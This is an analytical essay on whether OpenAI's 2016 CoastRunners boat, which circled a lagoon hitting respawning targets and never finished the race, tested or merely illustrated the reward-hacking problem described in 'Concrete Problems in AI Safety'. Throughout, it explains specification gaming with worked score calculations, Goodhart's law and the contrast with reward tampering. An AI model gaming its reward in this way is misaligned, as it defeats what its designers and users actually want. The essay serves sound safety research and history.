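# The CoastRunners boat and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety": tested prediction or later illustration?

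## The boat, the paper and the six months between them

CoastRunners is a boat-racing browser game. In 2016 the research laboratory OpenAI trained a program to play it. The program drove in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again, and scored higher than human players without ever finishing the race. The result became one of the most repeated examples in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm their designers did not intend.

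"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on ways machine learning systems could go wrong, appeared six months before OpenAI described the boat. One of the problems it covers is a system that gets a high score in a way its designer did not foresee. The boat fits that description closely, and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the paper and OpenAI's description of the boat. The boat may have tested a prediction, or people who already held a view may have chosen it because it illustrated that view so well. Both texts may also have repeated something researchers had known for years. All three readings rest on the same few documents, which leave much of the question open.

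*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), published in June, is a research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. They described five practical problems, reviewed earlier work on them and proposed experiments but ran none, mostly using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), published in December, is a blog post of under a thousand words by Jack Clark and Amodei, and is the source of almost everything known about the boat.

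### The terms

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a program, called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In *Universe* (2016), OpenAI described the standard procedure as starting an agent from scratch and letting it "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". Actions that happen to lead to reward become more frequent.

The reward function is the rule that turns what happens in the environment into the number the agent is trained to increase. In a video game, that number is often the score. Designers frequently cannot express what they want in a form a computer can calculate, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for understanding, but a pupil can also raise them by memorising answers to old exams.

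Reward hacking occurs when an agent obtains high reward in a way that satisfies the written objective but defeats the designer's intent. Researchers also call it reward gaming or specification gaming. The word "hacking" can mislead here because it also covers cases in which an agent tampers with the machinery that computes its reward, whereas the boat scored its points within the game's rules.

Philosophers of science distinguish prediction from accommodation. A prediction is a consequence that someone draws from a theory that wasn't built to fit that result. Accommodation means building or adjusting a theory to fit a result that is already known. Many people feel that a successful prediction supports a theory better than an accommodation does, though philosophers disagree about whether this is right.

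### What OpenAI reported

According to OpenAI's December post, most people take the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route. Clark and Amodei wrote that the team had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for measuring how well RL systems perform on racing games.

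The agent the team then trained ended up in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its score still averaged 20 percent above that of human players.

Clark and Amodei also made a stronger claim, that circling earned more than a boat could earn by completing the course in the normal way. This does not follow from the 20 percent figure, because an agent could beat human players by that much and still score less than a perfect run of the course. They gave no figures for the stronger claim and did not explain how the team had established it, though someone may have counted the targets along the route.

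They also suggested three ways to avoid such failures. An agent that learned by imitating human players would try to finish the race, because most humans do. A small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. An agent trained on many similar games might infer that racing games are usually about finishing. They warned that these methods could fail in their own ways, and they did not report trying any of them on CoastRunners. They mentioned the June paper once, as a longer discussion of the same issue.

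Clark and Amodei gave few details of the experiment. They did not name the algorithm, give the number of training runs or the training time, or release code for the experiment. They also did not say how many people supplied the human scores or how practised those people were. The phrase "on average" implies that the agent played several games, but a single trained agent could have played them all, so the phrase does not show whether a second agent, trained from scratch, would have ended up in the same lagoon.

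Other sources give background but don't fill these gaps. The most useful is OpenAI's announcement of Universe, its software for training and measuring agents on browser games and other programs. The team used Universe for the boat. A Universe agent received screen pixels as input and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI could not read a typical browser game's score from memory because each game stored it differently, so it trained a neural network to read the score off the screen and passed that number to the agent as its reward. The first release contained 1,000 games written for Flash, browser software common at the time, and 100 of them had reward functions.

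If the boat's reward came through the same channel, which seems likely, then nobody at OpenAI wrote a reward function for boat racing, and the team used the number that the game's makers had put on the screen, as it did for other games. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it had applied RL to several racing games and that this "worked" after some standard adjustments such as rescaling the rewards, but it did not say whether CoastRunners was one of them. If it was, anyone who looked only at the scores would have counted the boat as a success.

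OpenAI released a starter agent with Universe, and its settings for browser games are in the file *envs.py*. They shrink the picture, turn it grey, run the game at five frames a second and let the agent press the arrow keys and the letter x. The file has a special set of keys for a game called Neon Race but none for CoastRunners. The code gives a fair idea of what a simple Universe agent looked like, but it is not evidence that the boat ran on this code.

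Amodei discussed Universe a few months later in an interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He said he had worked on the machine-learning side of the project and had been excited about it as a test bed for safety. He described training an agent on one racing game, moving it to another and seeing how it misbehaved. That would test how agents cope with unfamiliar surroundings, which is a different problem from reward hacking, and his description does not help to reconstruct the boat experiment.

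The latest recollection is Clark's speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), given almost nine years after the event. Clark credited Amodei with finding the behaviour, which the December post does not do. He added no technical information, and his description differs slightly from the original. He described one high-score barrel in the centre of the course instead of three targets in an isolated lagoon. Where the two accounts conflict, the 2016 one is more reliable. The algorithm, the number of runs and the training time remain unknown.

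### Why going in circles pays

The calculation below shows how an agent can outscore a racer without racing. The numbers are invented, and chosen to produce the 20 percent gap that OpenAI reported.

Suppose that each target is worth one point and that crossing the finishing line is worth nothing. A boat that completes the course hits 30 targets in 120 seconds. A boat in the lagoon hits 3 targets in each circle, and a circle takes 10 seconds because that is how long the targets need to reappear. In 120 seconds the second boat completes 12 circles:

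- Racing: 30 targets in 120 seconds, or 0.25 points per second.
- Circling: 12 × 3 = 36 targets in 120 seconds, or 0.30 points per second.

The circling boat scores 36, which is 20 percent more than the racing boat's 30. A spectator sees one boat win the race and the other go nowhere, but the reward function has no term for the race, so the reward reflects only the difference in score.

If a circle takes *T* seconds, circling earns 3/*T* points per second, which beats racing's 0.25 whenever *T* is less than 12. If crashes and fires add one second to each circle, the circling boat still collects about 33 points in two minutes (120 × 3/11), more than the racer's 30. With both boats limited to 120 seconds, a bonus for finishing would make racing the better choice only if it were worth more than 6 targets. If the racer's game ends at the finishing line while the other boat can keep circling for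 240 seconds, the racer earns 30 points and the other boat 72, so the bonus would have to exceed 42.

None of this explains how the agent first found the lagoon. One plausible factor is that circling earns a reward every few seconds. OpenAI noted in the Universe announcement that the RL algorithms of the time handled dependencies over many timesteps poorly, and such an algorithm should learn a short loop with frequent rewards more easily than a whole course. But Clark and Amodei published no record of the training, so it is unclear whether the agent ever completed a lap before it started circling.

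### The dates

The documents give the following sequence, all of it in 2016.

- **21 June.** The June paper appeared as a preprint. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a short notice on the laboratory's website, bears the same date and refers to "today's paper". Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced it for Google on a page dated 22 June.
- **About July.** Amodei left Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and joined OpenAI. The month is his own estimate, from the interview with Wiblin a year later.
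- **25 July.** The authors of the June paper posted a revised version.
- **31 August.** Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, published a conversation with Amodei for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Amodei called the June paper an agenda and said that he and his co-authors intended to follow it with papers on the same problems "in actual real systems". He was already working on that at OpenAI.
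- **5 December.** OpenAI released Universe. Its announcement carries this date, and so does the issue of Clark's newsletter, Clark (2016), in *OpenAI reveals its Universe, DeepMind figures out catastrophic forgetting*, that reports the launch as having just happened.
- **21 December.** OpenAI published the December post, six months to the day after the paper and sixteen days after the software.

Clark and Amodei did not give the date of the experiment itself. They wrote only that OpenAI had "recently started using" Universe for new RL experiments. The training must have happened before 21 December, and may well have happened before 5 December, because OpenAI already had results from racing games to report when it released Universe that day.

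The start of the window matters more for the question of prediction, and it is less certain. If Clark remembers correctly that Amodei found the behaviour, then Amodei presumably found it after he arrived at OpenAI in about July, and therefore after the June paper. The word "recently" suggests the autumn or early winter rather than the summer. The August conversation is weak evidence for the same timing. Its explanation of reward hacking uses the cleaning robot from the June paper and doesn't mention a boat, but people leave good examples out of interviews for many reasons.

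The AI Incident Database's entry on the boat, *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*, does not provide an independent date. It gives 22 December in one field and 21 December in another, marks the date as an estimate, and lists the December post as its only source.

The two texts' order of publication is certain. The experiment very likely came after the paper too, but the evidence for this is an approximate starting date and a memory almost nine years old. Nothing in the record suggests an earlier run, though no public training log rules one out.

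### The authors and where they worked

The first page of the June paper lists six authors: Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford University, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI. A note marks Amodei and Olah as equal contributors.

The August transcript has these affiliations wrong. In Conn's version, Amodei mentions collaborators from Berkeley, then "Paul Christiano from Stanford", then Steinhardt from OpenAI, and finally Schulman with no institution. Amodei was evidently naming each institution before the person, and the transcriber misplaced the commas. If each institution is paired with the name after it, the list matches the paper. The same transcript attributes the explanation of reward hacking to Seth Baum, the other guest, although the passage reads like Amodei's answer to Baum's question.

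Clark and Amodei, who wrote the December post, were both at OpenAI when it appeared. Clark, a former technology journalist, did not help write the June paper. In the credits for Universe, OpenAI listed him under communications and partnerships. It listed Amodei under "initial agent results", with six other people, and under "RL baselines", with Harri Edwards. Those credits do not mention CoastRunners, but they are consistent with Clark's memory that Amodei was the one who worked with the agents.

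Amodei is thus the only person named on both texts, but the institutions overlap more than that suggests. OpenAI was connected with the June paper from the start through Schulman, and announced it as a paper that Google Brain researchers had led and its own people had helped write. Christiano later joined Amodei at OpenAI. Amodei told Wiblin that by July 2017 the two made up OpenAI's safety team, with a third member about to start.

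The circle of people around them was also small. Karnofsky (2016), in a piece also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the June paper on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation with an interest in AI risk. He disclosed that four of the paper's six authors were friends and technical advisors of the project.

This overlap is no reason to doubt that the boat did what Clark and Amodei described. They published a video of it, and their explanation, a score that didn't depend on progress, is simple. But the report came from a laboratory that already had ties to the June paper. A lead author of the paper helped write the only first-hand account from the time and, if Clark's memory is right, also noticed the boat.

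## The case that the boat bore out a stated prediction

Any prediction the boat confirmed must be in the June paper's section "Avoiding Reward Hacking". In that section, Amodei and colleagues defined reward hacking, listed six sources of it, forecast that it would become more common, and conceded that the simple systems of the time might not show it. The boat supports some of these statements much better than others.

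Clark and Amodei did not claim a successful prediction in OpenAI's December post, and Amodei did not claim one when he described the boat to Wiblin in July 2017. Anthropic, the company he now heads, later used the boat in an article on reward tampering as one example of a behaviour that researchers had studied for years, but did not call it a confirmed prediction either. Anyone who thinks it was one therefore has to build the case from the documents.

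### What the authors committed themselves to

Amodei and colleagues first defined the problem as an agent gaming its objective with a solution that is "valid in some literal sense" but defeats the designer's intent. They wrote that this can lead to "coherent but unanticipated behavior". Most of this is definition, which no experiment can confirm, but it includes the modest claim that such solutions occur in practice. The boat is a clear example because its behaviour was coherent, with turns timed to when the targets reappeared, and Clark and Amodei called it unexpected.

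"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reports that reward hacking had appeared in many unrelated fields, suggests that it may be "a deep and general problem", and calls it "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". The paper adds that the problem might also become more severe as reward functions grow more complicated and agents act over longer periods. The forecast includes no rate or date.

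"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also claims that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". This nearly follows from how RL training works, since an agent that gets more reward from circling than from anything else it has tried gets no push to leave. The boat did keep circling, through fires and collisions, but this is weak support for the claim. An agent that has finished learning will repeat whatever it learned, and Clark and Amodei did not report whether further training would have moved the boat out of the lagoon. The June paper's concern was also about agents that run for a long time, which a browser game hardly tests.

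"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also hedges, saying that "in today's relatively simple systems these problems may not occur", or that developers may be able to correct them without much harm. Its example is a system for placing advertisements, whose faults would show up in testing or cost some revenue before someone replaced it. But later in the same paragraph it notes that modern RL agents already exploit glitches to win video games, so the hedge can't mean that nothing of the kind was happening in 2016. Olah, announcing the paper for Google, described all five of its problems as "minor issues today" that would be important for future systems.

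The last claim is about causes, and it matters most for the boat. Amodei and colleagues thought it might be more fruitful to see bad objectives as the product of general causes that make a good objective hard to choose than to treat cases of reward hacking as unrelated mistakes by incompetent designers, to be fixed by choosing a better objective next time. If they were right, competent people who know about the problem should still run into it.

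At least one early reader took the paper's warning about reward hacking as a forecast, without needing the boat as an example. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, wrote the day after the paper appeared that reward hacking was "likely to happen by default" unless researchers learned to guard against it. Her claim is stronger than the paper's own wording, because it applies to any unguarded system and leaves out the condition about growing complexity. On her reading, one would expect trouble from an agent trained on a raw game score.

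The quotations above come from the revision of 25 July. The revised file is 52 kilobytes and the original was 51, but the paper's public listing doesn't describe the changes. The announcements by Olah and by OpenAI and the comment by Krakovna, all from 21 and 22 June, show that the original already included the problem and the robot that games its reward. They don't show whether the forecast, the hedge and the remark about stopping were worded exactly the same in June. Even if some of the wording dates from July, it was published almost five months before the December post, and probably before the experiment too.

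### Six sources of reward hacking

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes six sources of reward hacking in enough detail that we can ask whether the boat failed in one of those ways.

| Source | How it leads to reward hacking | Example in the June paper |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The agent can check its results only through imperfect perception | A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess closes its eyes |
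| Complicated systems | Flaws become more likely as the agent and its range of strategies grow, as bugs do in larger programs | An agent could in principle run its own code from inside Super Mario |
| Abstract rewards | The reward depends on a concept that a neural network has learned, and unusual inputs can fool the network | Inputs that exploit a network's errors, known as adversarial examples |
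| Goodhart's law | A measure that normally goes along with success stops doing so under strong optimisation | A robot that earns reward for using bleach pours it down the drain |
| Feedback loops | Part of the objective reinforces itself until it drowns out the intent | Popular advertisements appear in larger type and become more popular still |
| Environmental embedding | Some physical device computes the reward, and the agent can interfere with it | An agent playing a board game tampers with the sensor that counts the score |

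Environmental embedding, usually called wireheading, is the easiest to rule out because it requires the agent to alter whatever produces the reward. The boat did not alter the score counter. It earned its points by hitting targets, as any player would. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for learning reward functions from people, uses separate names for the two failures. It cites the December post for "reward gaming", in which the reward function wrongly gives high reward to unwanted behaviour, and distinguishes this from "reward tampering", in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward.

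Partially observed goals do not explain the boat's behavior either. The cleaning robot would gain nothing by closing its eyes if it had perfect knowledge of the room, whereas the CoastRunners agent would have earned the same reward by circling even with perfect knowledge of the course and every boat on it. The agent's reward probably did depend on a network that extracted the score from the screen, but that does not explain why circling raised the score.

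Abstract rewards are a poor match because the boat's reward was a count of points, which is far from an abstract concept. A neural network may have read the digits, but nothing suggests that it misread them. The idea does appear elsewhere in the December post, where Clark and Amodei warned that a neural network inferring rewards from many similar games might give high reward to situations that match no sensible goal.

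The two remaining candidates besides Goodhart's law fit in part. The game was complicated enough to let a boat leave the route and stay away. If it had only allowed steering left and right along a fixed track, the boat would have had no lagoon to find. But Amodei and colleagues had in mind something like a software bug under this heading, and the boat's behavior didn't depend on one. As for feedback loops, Amodei told Wiblin in an interview that the targets also gave the boat turbo, so that it went "faster and faster", a detail missing from the December post. Speed would then help it hit more targets, which would bring more speed. The loop would soon be limited, since the boat had to wait for the targets to reappear. In any case, Amodei and colleagues regarded feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law.

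### Why Goodhart's law fits best

Amodei and colleagues quoted a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a metric stops being a good metric once people use it as a target. Normally, a robot that cleans more uses more bleach, so you can judge how much it has cleaned by how much bleach it has used. If you reward the robot for using bleach, this measure is no longer reliable, because pouring bleach away is easier than cleaning.

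The score in CoastRunners stood in a similar relation to racing. The targets lay along the route, so someone who drove the route well would usually collect more of them than someone who didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers that continue the earlier example, that there are four ways to play:

- Drifting about at random scores 5 points and never finishes.
- Racing clumsily scores 20 points and finishes half the time.
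- Racing well scores 30 points and always finishes.
- Circling in the lagoon scores 36 points and never finishes.

Across the first three, a higher score goes with a better chance of finishing, so anyone who had seen only those would call the score a good proxy. The fourth has the highest score without a better chance of finishing. Training an agent to increase its score would favour each step from the first to the third, so for a while the agent would seem to be learning to race, though whether the real agent went through such a stage is unknown. The same training would then also favour the step from the third to the fourth.

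Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, later gave this a precise form. They called a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Take finishing the race as the true reward, worth 1, and let an agent circle with probability *p* and race well otherwise. Then:

- Expected score: 30(1 − *p*) + 36*p* = 30 + 6*p*.
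- Expected true reward: 1 − *p*.

At *p* = 0.5 the agent averages 33 points and finishes half its races. Any increase in *p* raises the score and lowers the chance of finishing, so the score is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that very few proxies are unhackable. If an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two genuinely different reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, giving the same reward whatever the agent does. This proof establishes what is possible, not whether a particular agent, trained for a particular time, will reach the behaviour that separates the proxy from the aim. The CoastRunners agent did reach it. The proof came six years after the June paper, so nobody could have cited it to support the forecast in 2016, but it shows that the authors were right to expect this weakness in more than a few badly designed rewards.

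Goodhart's law applies to measures that normally go along with success, so the boat fits the law only if human players with higher scores also finished the race more often. Clark and Amodei published no figures on this, and nobody else reported checking it. It seems likely, given where the targets were and how people play racing games. If it was false, the score was a bad measure from the start, and the example shows a careless choice of measure more than the effect of strong optimisation.

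The closest match in the June paper is an example outside the list of six. A robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up may make new messes to clean. The designer rewards an event in the hope that repeating it will lead to a clean office, but the agent finds a way to repeat the event without making the office any cleaner. CoastRunners also gave a reward for each target, and the boat didn't need to create new ones because the game replaced them automatically. OpenAI described the mess-making robot in its own words in its notice of 21 June, so this version of the problem was public from the first day.

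### How Amodei explained the problem in August

In a conversation that Conn published on 31 August 2016, between the dates of the two texts, Amodei sorted the paper's five problems into three groups according to where things go wrong in building a system. He put reward hacking in the first group, where the objective itself is wrong. He described a designer who has something in mind, tries to formalise it, and pushes the system to pursue the result. "Unbeknownst to you, that was actually the wrong thing to do", he said.

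This describes CoastRunners well, but the examples of reward hacking in the conversation all involve cleaning. A cleaning robot might close its eyes, or push the mess under a desk or into a closet, as a dishonest human cleaner might if the owner of the house didn't check. The only general factor mentioned in the conversation is that a system that can't see everything may have an incentive to hide things from itself or others. This matches the paper's first source of reward hacking, partially observed goals, which fits the boat poorly.

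The only game named in the August conversation is Go, which Amodei used to explain what an objective function is. The objective for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is the share of games it wins. A designer who wants a program to win at Go can measure exactly that. CoastRunners gave points for something other than what most players were trying to do, and nothing in the conversation suggests that Amodei was thinking about such games.

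Other summaries from the time had a similar emphasis. Krakovna gave wireheading as another name for reward hacking. OpenAI put the two together in one heading, and its first example was an agent that distorts its own observations. Olah's example was a robot that covers messes with material it can't see through. Someone who knew the June paper only from these summaries would probably have expected problems with perception. The paper also included the possibility that an agent with a clear view of the game would play by its rules and still ignore the race, but as one item among several.

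In the same conversation, Amodei said he wanted to work by suspecting that a system has a problem, testing for it, finding that it has part of the problem, and trying again. This is some evidence that he saw the June paper as a source of hypotheses to check. The evidence for the prediction reading would be stronger if the boat example had come from such a check.

### A game chosen to measure performance

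OpenAI chose CoastRunners as a performance benchmark, not to test the prediction. This weakens the case that the boat bore out a prediction in one way but strengthens it in another. The experiment proposed in the June paper would have required researchers to build an environment with a reward flaw in it, and an agent that exploits a deliberate flaw is little evidence of how often such flaws occur elsewhere. The makers of CoastRunners designed its scoring for human players. OpenAI wanted a score that worked, and an agent that went in circles made the game less useful as a benchmark.

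The team also believed that the score worked, although six months earlier "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with Amodei as a lead author, had warned about measures that are "seemingly highly correlated" with the task. Clark and Amodei wrote only that "we", meaning the whole team, had assumed the scoring was sound, so Amodei himself may not have picked the game or thought about its scoring. Even so, a group that included him made the mistake he had described, in good faith. This is the best evidence the boat offers for the claim about causes, because incompetence or ignorance of the problem is a poor explanation for a mistake by such a group.

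The boat is not conclusive evidence. The team appears to have adopted ready-made scores for many games at once, and perhaps nobody looked closely at where the targets were in CoastRunners. If so, haste explains the error about as well as any deep difficulty in choosing objectives. Someone who spent an afternoon playing the game for points might have found the lagoon.

The June paper suggests that its authors were inclined to trust game scores. In a different section, on supervising agents with limited feedback, Amodei and colleagues proposed teaching an agent to play Atari games mostly from the score displayed on the screen. They warned that the agent might find a way to change the displayed score without changing the real one, which they treated as the standard of success. In CoastRunners the displayed score was, as far as anyone knows, accurate, but the real score was a poor standard of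 success. The paper's general account covers the boat, but when Amodei and colleagues discussed video game scores, they were concerned with a different failure.

Amodei later told Wiblin that in one sense "you shouldn't be surprised", because circling is the correct solution if the aim is to get the most points. In the December post, he and Clark had called the behaviour unexpected. Both descriptions are fair. Someone who knows where the targets are and how quickly they return can work out that circling pays, but someone who knows only the June paper can conclude just that some games will have a weakness of this kind, without knowing which games or what the weakness will be. Amodei said that a designer can look at a reward function, think he knows what it means, and get very different behaviour.

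An account that identifies a mechanism should also help identify remedies, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does this reasonably well. It suggests capping the reward, but warns that a cap stops only strategies with extreme payoffs and that the designer might need to limit the total instead of the amount per step. In the invented example, a limit per step would do nothing, because the circling boat hits ordinary targets for ordinary points. A total limit of 30 points would remove the circling boat's higher score, but that boat would reach the limit after ten circles, or 100 seconds, while the racer would need 120. An agent that preferred its reward sooner would still circle. The paper's suggestion to combine several proxies for the same goal looks more promising, since distance along the course would expose the circling at once. Nobody reported trying either remedy on CoastRunners, so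 this is only evidence that the analysis applies to the case.

### Whether a general claim can predict a particular boat

An obvious objection to calling this a prediction is that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June, specified no game, algorithm, rate or date. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse gives the day and the place, so anyone can check it. By that standard, the paper made no prediction about the boat.

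The reply is that many scientific claims describe mechanisms, and people test them against cases the claims never mentioned. Engineers know that repeated loads can crack a metal part that could easily bear any one of them, but they can't predict from this alone which axle will break or when. If an axle breaks after years of moderate loads, and the fracture shows the marks of a slowly growing crack, the break still counts in favour of the account because the details match the mechanism it describes. A break from a single violent blow would not count.

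The boat does well by this standard. Its failure had the features that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ascribes to Goodhart's law: a measure that looked sound to the people who adopted it, an agent that scored very well on that measure, and an outcome that none of those people wanted. This is more than a loose resemblance, and the paper's description appeared in print before the team reported the result and very probably before it ran the experiment. The prediction reading would have little support if the boat had failed because the agent couldn't steer, or because the score reader misread the digits as the boat passed a bright object.

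The reply works for only some of the section's statements. It supports the claim that agents can satisfy an objective while defeating its purpose, and the description of how this happens. It gives some support to the claim that the causes are general. It gives very little to the forecast, because "more common" is a statement about frequency, which a single case can't establish. The agent was also probably simple compared with the future agents discussed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so if the boat bears on complexity at all, it shows that reward hacking doesn't need much of it. "Concrete Problems" had allowed for that too, by saying that such problems might not occur in simple systems, or might occur and do little harm. The boat was in a video game and harmed nobody.

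## The case that the boat was an illustration chosen afterwards

People who test a claim usually state it first and explain what result would count against it. Clark and Amodei did neither in OpenAI's December post. They wrote that OpenAI had started running RL experiments in Universe and that "sometimes these experiments illustrate some of the issues with RL", and gave the boat as an example. The post could be accurate even if the boat tested nothing. Taken at face value, its wording means that the agent misbehaved first, someone at OpenAI recognised a problem that already had a name, and the laboratory published the case because it made the problem easy to see.

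### The wording of the December post

Clark and Amodei opened OpenAI's December post by saying that RL algorithms can break in surprising ways. They said they would look at one kind of failure, a misspecified reward function, before describing the game. They then returned to the general point, writing that designers often can't capture exactly what they want and so "frequently" use imperfect but easily measured proxies, which often works well but sometimes doesn't. One agent in one game can't show how frequently designers use proxies or how often the proxies work, and Clark and Amodei didn't suggest that it could. They already believed these general claims and used the boat to illustrate them.

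Their only reference to the June paper also supports this reading. They wrote that they had "also explored this issue at greater length" there, as if the paper were a longer treatment of the same subject. They got its title slightly wrong, calling it "Concrete Problems on AI Safety", though that means little by itself. They quoted none of the paper's statements about reward hacking, not even the forecast that it would become more common. Writers who thought they had just confirmed a prediction would normally quote it, especially when one of them had helped write it.

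The title of the post, "Faulty reward functions in the wild", also fits an illustration, because people usually say something is "in the wild" when they already know what it looks like. But the phrase also implies that nobody at OpenAI had created the fault, which supports the case that the boat was a tested prediction.

The team expected a high score to go with finishing the race, and the opposite happened. If training the agent tested anything, it tested whether the CoastRunners score was a fair measure of racing, and it turned out not to be. This result about one game's scoring would have tested the June paper only if someone had said beforehand that the paper's account implied trouble with this game, or with some share of the games in the collection.

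At the end of the post, Clark and Amodei wrote that they hoped Universe would help OpenAI "discover and address new failure modes at a rapid pace". This describes exploration, in which researchers try many things and see what goes wrong. Exploration is a respectable way to find failures to explain, but it doesn't test a theory unless someone has said in advance what the theory predicts.

### The experiment proposed in the June paper

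The June paper suggests experiments on each of its five problems. On reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues observed that earlier work had been mostly theoretical and asked for experiments that "could induce the problem and test solutions". They suggested one based on the "delusion box", an idea from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's paper "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents".

A delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses and lets the agent rewrite what it observes. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points minus one for each mess it sees, and the office contains 8 messes. Its reward starts at 2 and rises to 7 if it cleans up 5 messes. If it instead uses the box to show itself a spotless floor, its reward rises to 10 at once, but all 8 messes are still there.

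Let *s* be the state of the world, *d* whatever the box does to the agent's view, and *r* the rule that turns what the agent observes into reward. The agent receives *r*(*d*(*s*)).

- Without the box, *d*(*s*) = *s*, so the robot can raise its reward only by changing the office.
- With the box, the robot can choose a *d* that always shows the best-paid scene, and the state of the office no longer affects its reward.

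The rule *r* may be perfectly sensible here. If you take the box away, the robot has to clean.

CoastRunners has the opposite structure. As far as anyone knows, nothing distorted the agent's view of its score, so *d*(*s*) = *s* throughout. The agent raised its reward by actually hitting targets, and the fault was in *r*, which gave points for something other than racing. There is no box to remove, so someone would have to change the scoring.

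Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, illustrated the difference in an interview, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). He imagined an agent that plays basketball for a high score. He said a reasonably intelligent agent would get good at basketball, but a superintelligent one would learn that the score is only current flowing through the scoreboard, and would re-solder the scoreboard to show 9,999. The boat was more like a player who finds a way to score that the rules allow but that ruins the game as a contest.

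Amodei and colleagues noted that researchers could attach a delusion box to any RL environment, but thought it more valuable to build environments where a more realistic version arises naturally. In a detailed enough physics simulation, for instance, an agent might alter the light waves around it and so change what it sees. They wanted to develop ways of learning that keep an agent working on the external goal in many such environments. An experiment would therefore have succeeded if the agent had been able to delude itself but didn't.

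OpenAI's December experiment contained no opportunity for self-delusion, no comparison between learning methods and no agent that resisted temptation. A reader of the June proposal who was waiting for its results would not have recognised the boat as one of them. The boat comes closer to meeting the broader request for experiments that induce the problem and test solutions. It did induce the problem, though by accident, and Clark and Amodei listed possible solutions without reporting a trial of any.

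### What Amodei wanted from Universe

When OpenAI released Universe, it did not present it as a tool for safety research. In his newsletter that day, Clark called it a platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence". He hoped it would advance RL research as good datasets had advanced other parts of AI, and he did not mention safety.

Amodei had another use in mind. In July 2017 he described to Wiblin a safety test bed in which an agent trained on one racing game moves to another. He hoped to use it to study the June paper's fifth problem, robustness to distributional shift, in which a system faces conditions that differ from its training. The paper's example is a robot that learns to clean offices and then uses strategies that are dangerous on a factory floor.

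Clark and Amodei described a related risk in OpenAI's December post, but as a warning about one of their proposed remedies. An agent trained on many racing games in which leaving the road has only minor consequences might wrongly conclude that leaving the road also matters little in a new, higher-stakes setting.

A transfer experiment would measure how an agent's behaviour changes between a familiar game and a new one. The CoastRunners agent failed to race properly in the game it had trained on, although it outscored people on the measure it had trained on. In a transfer experiment, its circling in the lagoon would have been a problem during training, before the test began, because researchers could learn little from such an agent about how racing skill carries over to a new game.

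Amodei's plan was still somewhat related to what happened. He told Wiblin that Universe would also let researchers study "open world problems", in which an agent has a wide space to explore and many actions to choose from. The lagoon lay off the racing route, so an agent with less room to explore would not have found it. Amodei also mentioned doing some work on transfer learning that was partly motivated by safety. The internal benchmark of racing games may have been connected with that work, though this is not documented. If it was, the team came across the boat's behaviour while preparing to study a different safety problem.

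Amodei said this seven months after the December post, so he could have been attributing a purpose to the project in hindsight. But at least one other safety researcher saw the same potential in Universe in December 2016. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, a report on that year's main machine learning conference, Krakovna (2016) called Universe and a similar release by DeepMind "promising for testing safety properties" of algorithms.

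By July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin, OpenAI was giving the Universe test bed less emphasis. Less than a year earlier, it had hoped to use Universe to discover new failure modes "at a rapid pace". Universe connected agents to games through a browser, so the many copies of an agent ran out of step with one another, which had proved hard to combine with machine learning. OpenAI was moving the same idea to a more synchronous environment.

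### Testimony from 2016 and 2017

The closest thing to a casual remark about the boat from the time is an item in Clark's newsletter, six days after the post. In *AI & neuroscience, brain-based autotuning, and faulty reward functions*, Clark (2016) wrote that computers tend to interpret instructions literally and obtusely, which leads to surprises when people train RL agents. "We've run into issues relating to this at OpenAI", he continued, so he and Amodei had written a short post to share their findings. "Run into" suggests that they came across the problem while doing something else. A defender of the prediction reading could point to the word "findings", but Clark recommended the post mainly for its video. He put a joke above the item in which HAL, the computer from *2001*, cleans a room in the wrong way. The June paper's cleaning robot was evidently still the standard example, and Clark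 was adding a boat to it.

The other early reader's reaction is stronger evidence. In June, Krakovna had written that reward hacking was likely to happen by default, a stronger forecast than the paper's, so she had as much reason as anyone outside OpenAI to announce in December that a forecast had come true. Instead, she called the boat an "entertaining and instructive demonstration" and wrote that it "illustrates" how hard it is to design reward functions that an agent can't exploit. She was writing one sentence in a conference report and may have had no room for more, but she used the same verb that Clark and Amodei had used a week before.

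Amodei came to explain reward hacking with a real example, the boat, instead of an imaginary one, the cleaning robot. He used the robot in the conversation that Conn published in August 2016. When Wiblin asked him in July 2017 to describe some of the concrete problems, he began with reward hacking and said, "I had an example of like a boat race". He already had a real example of distributional shift, the Google photo system that labelled black people as gorillas, and he used it in both conversations.

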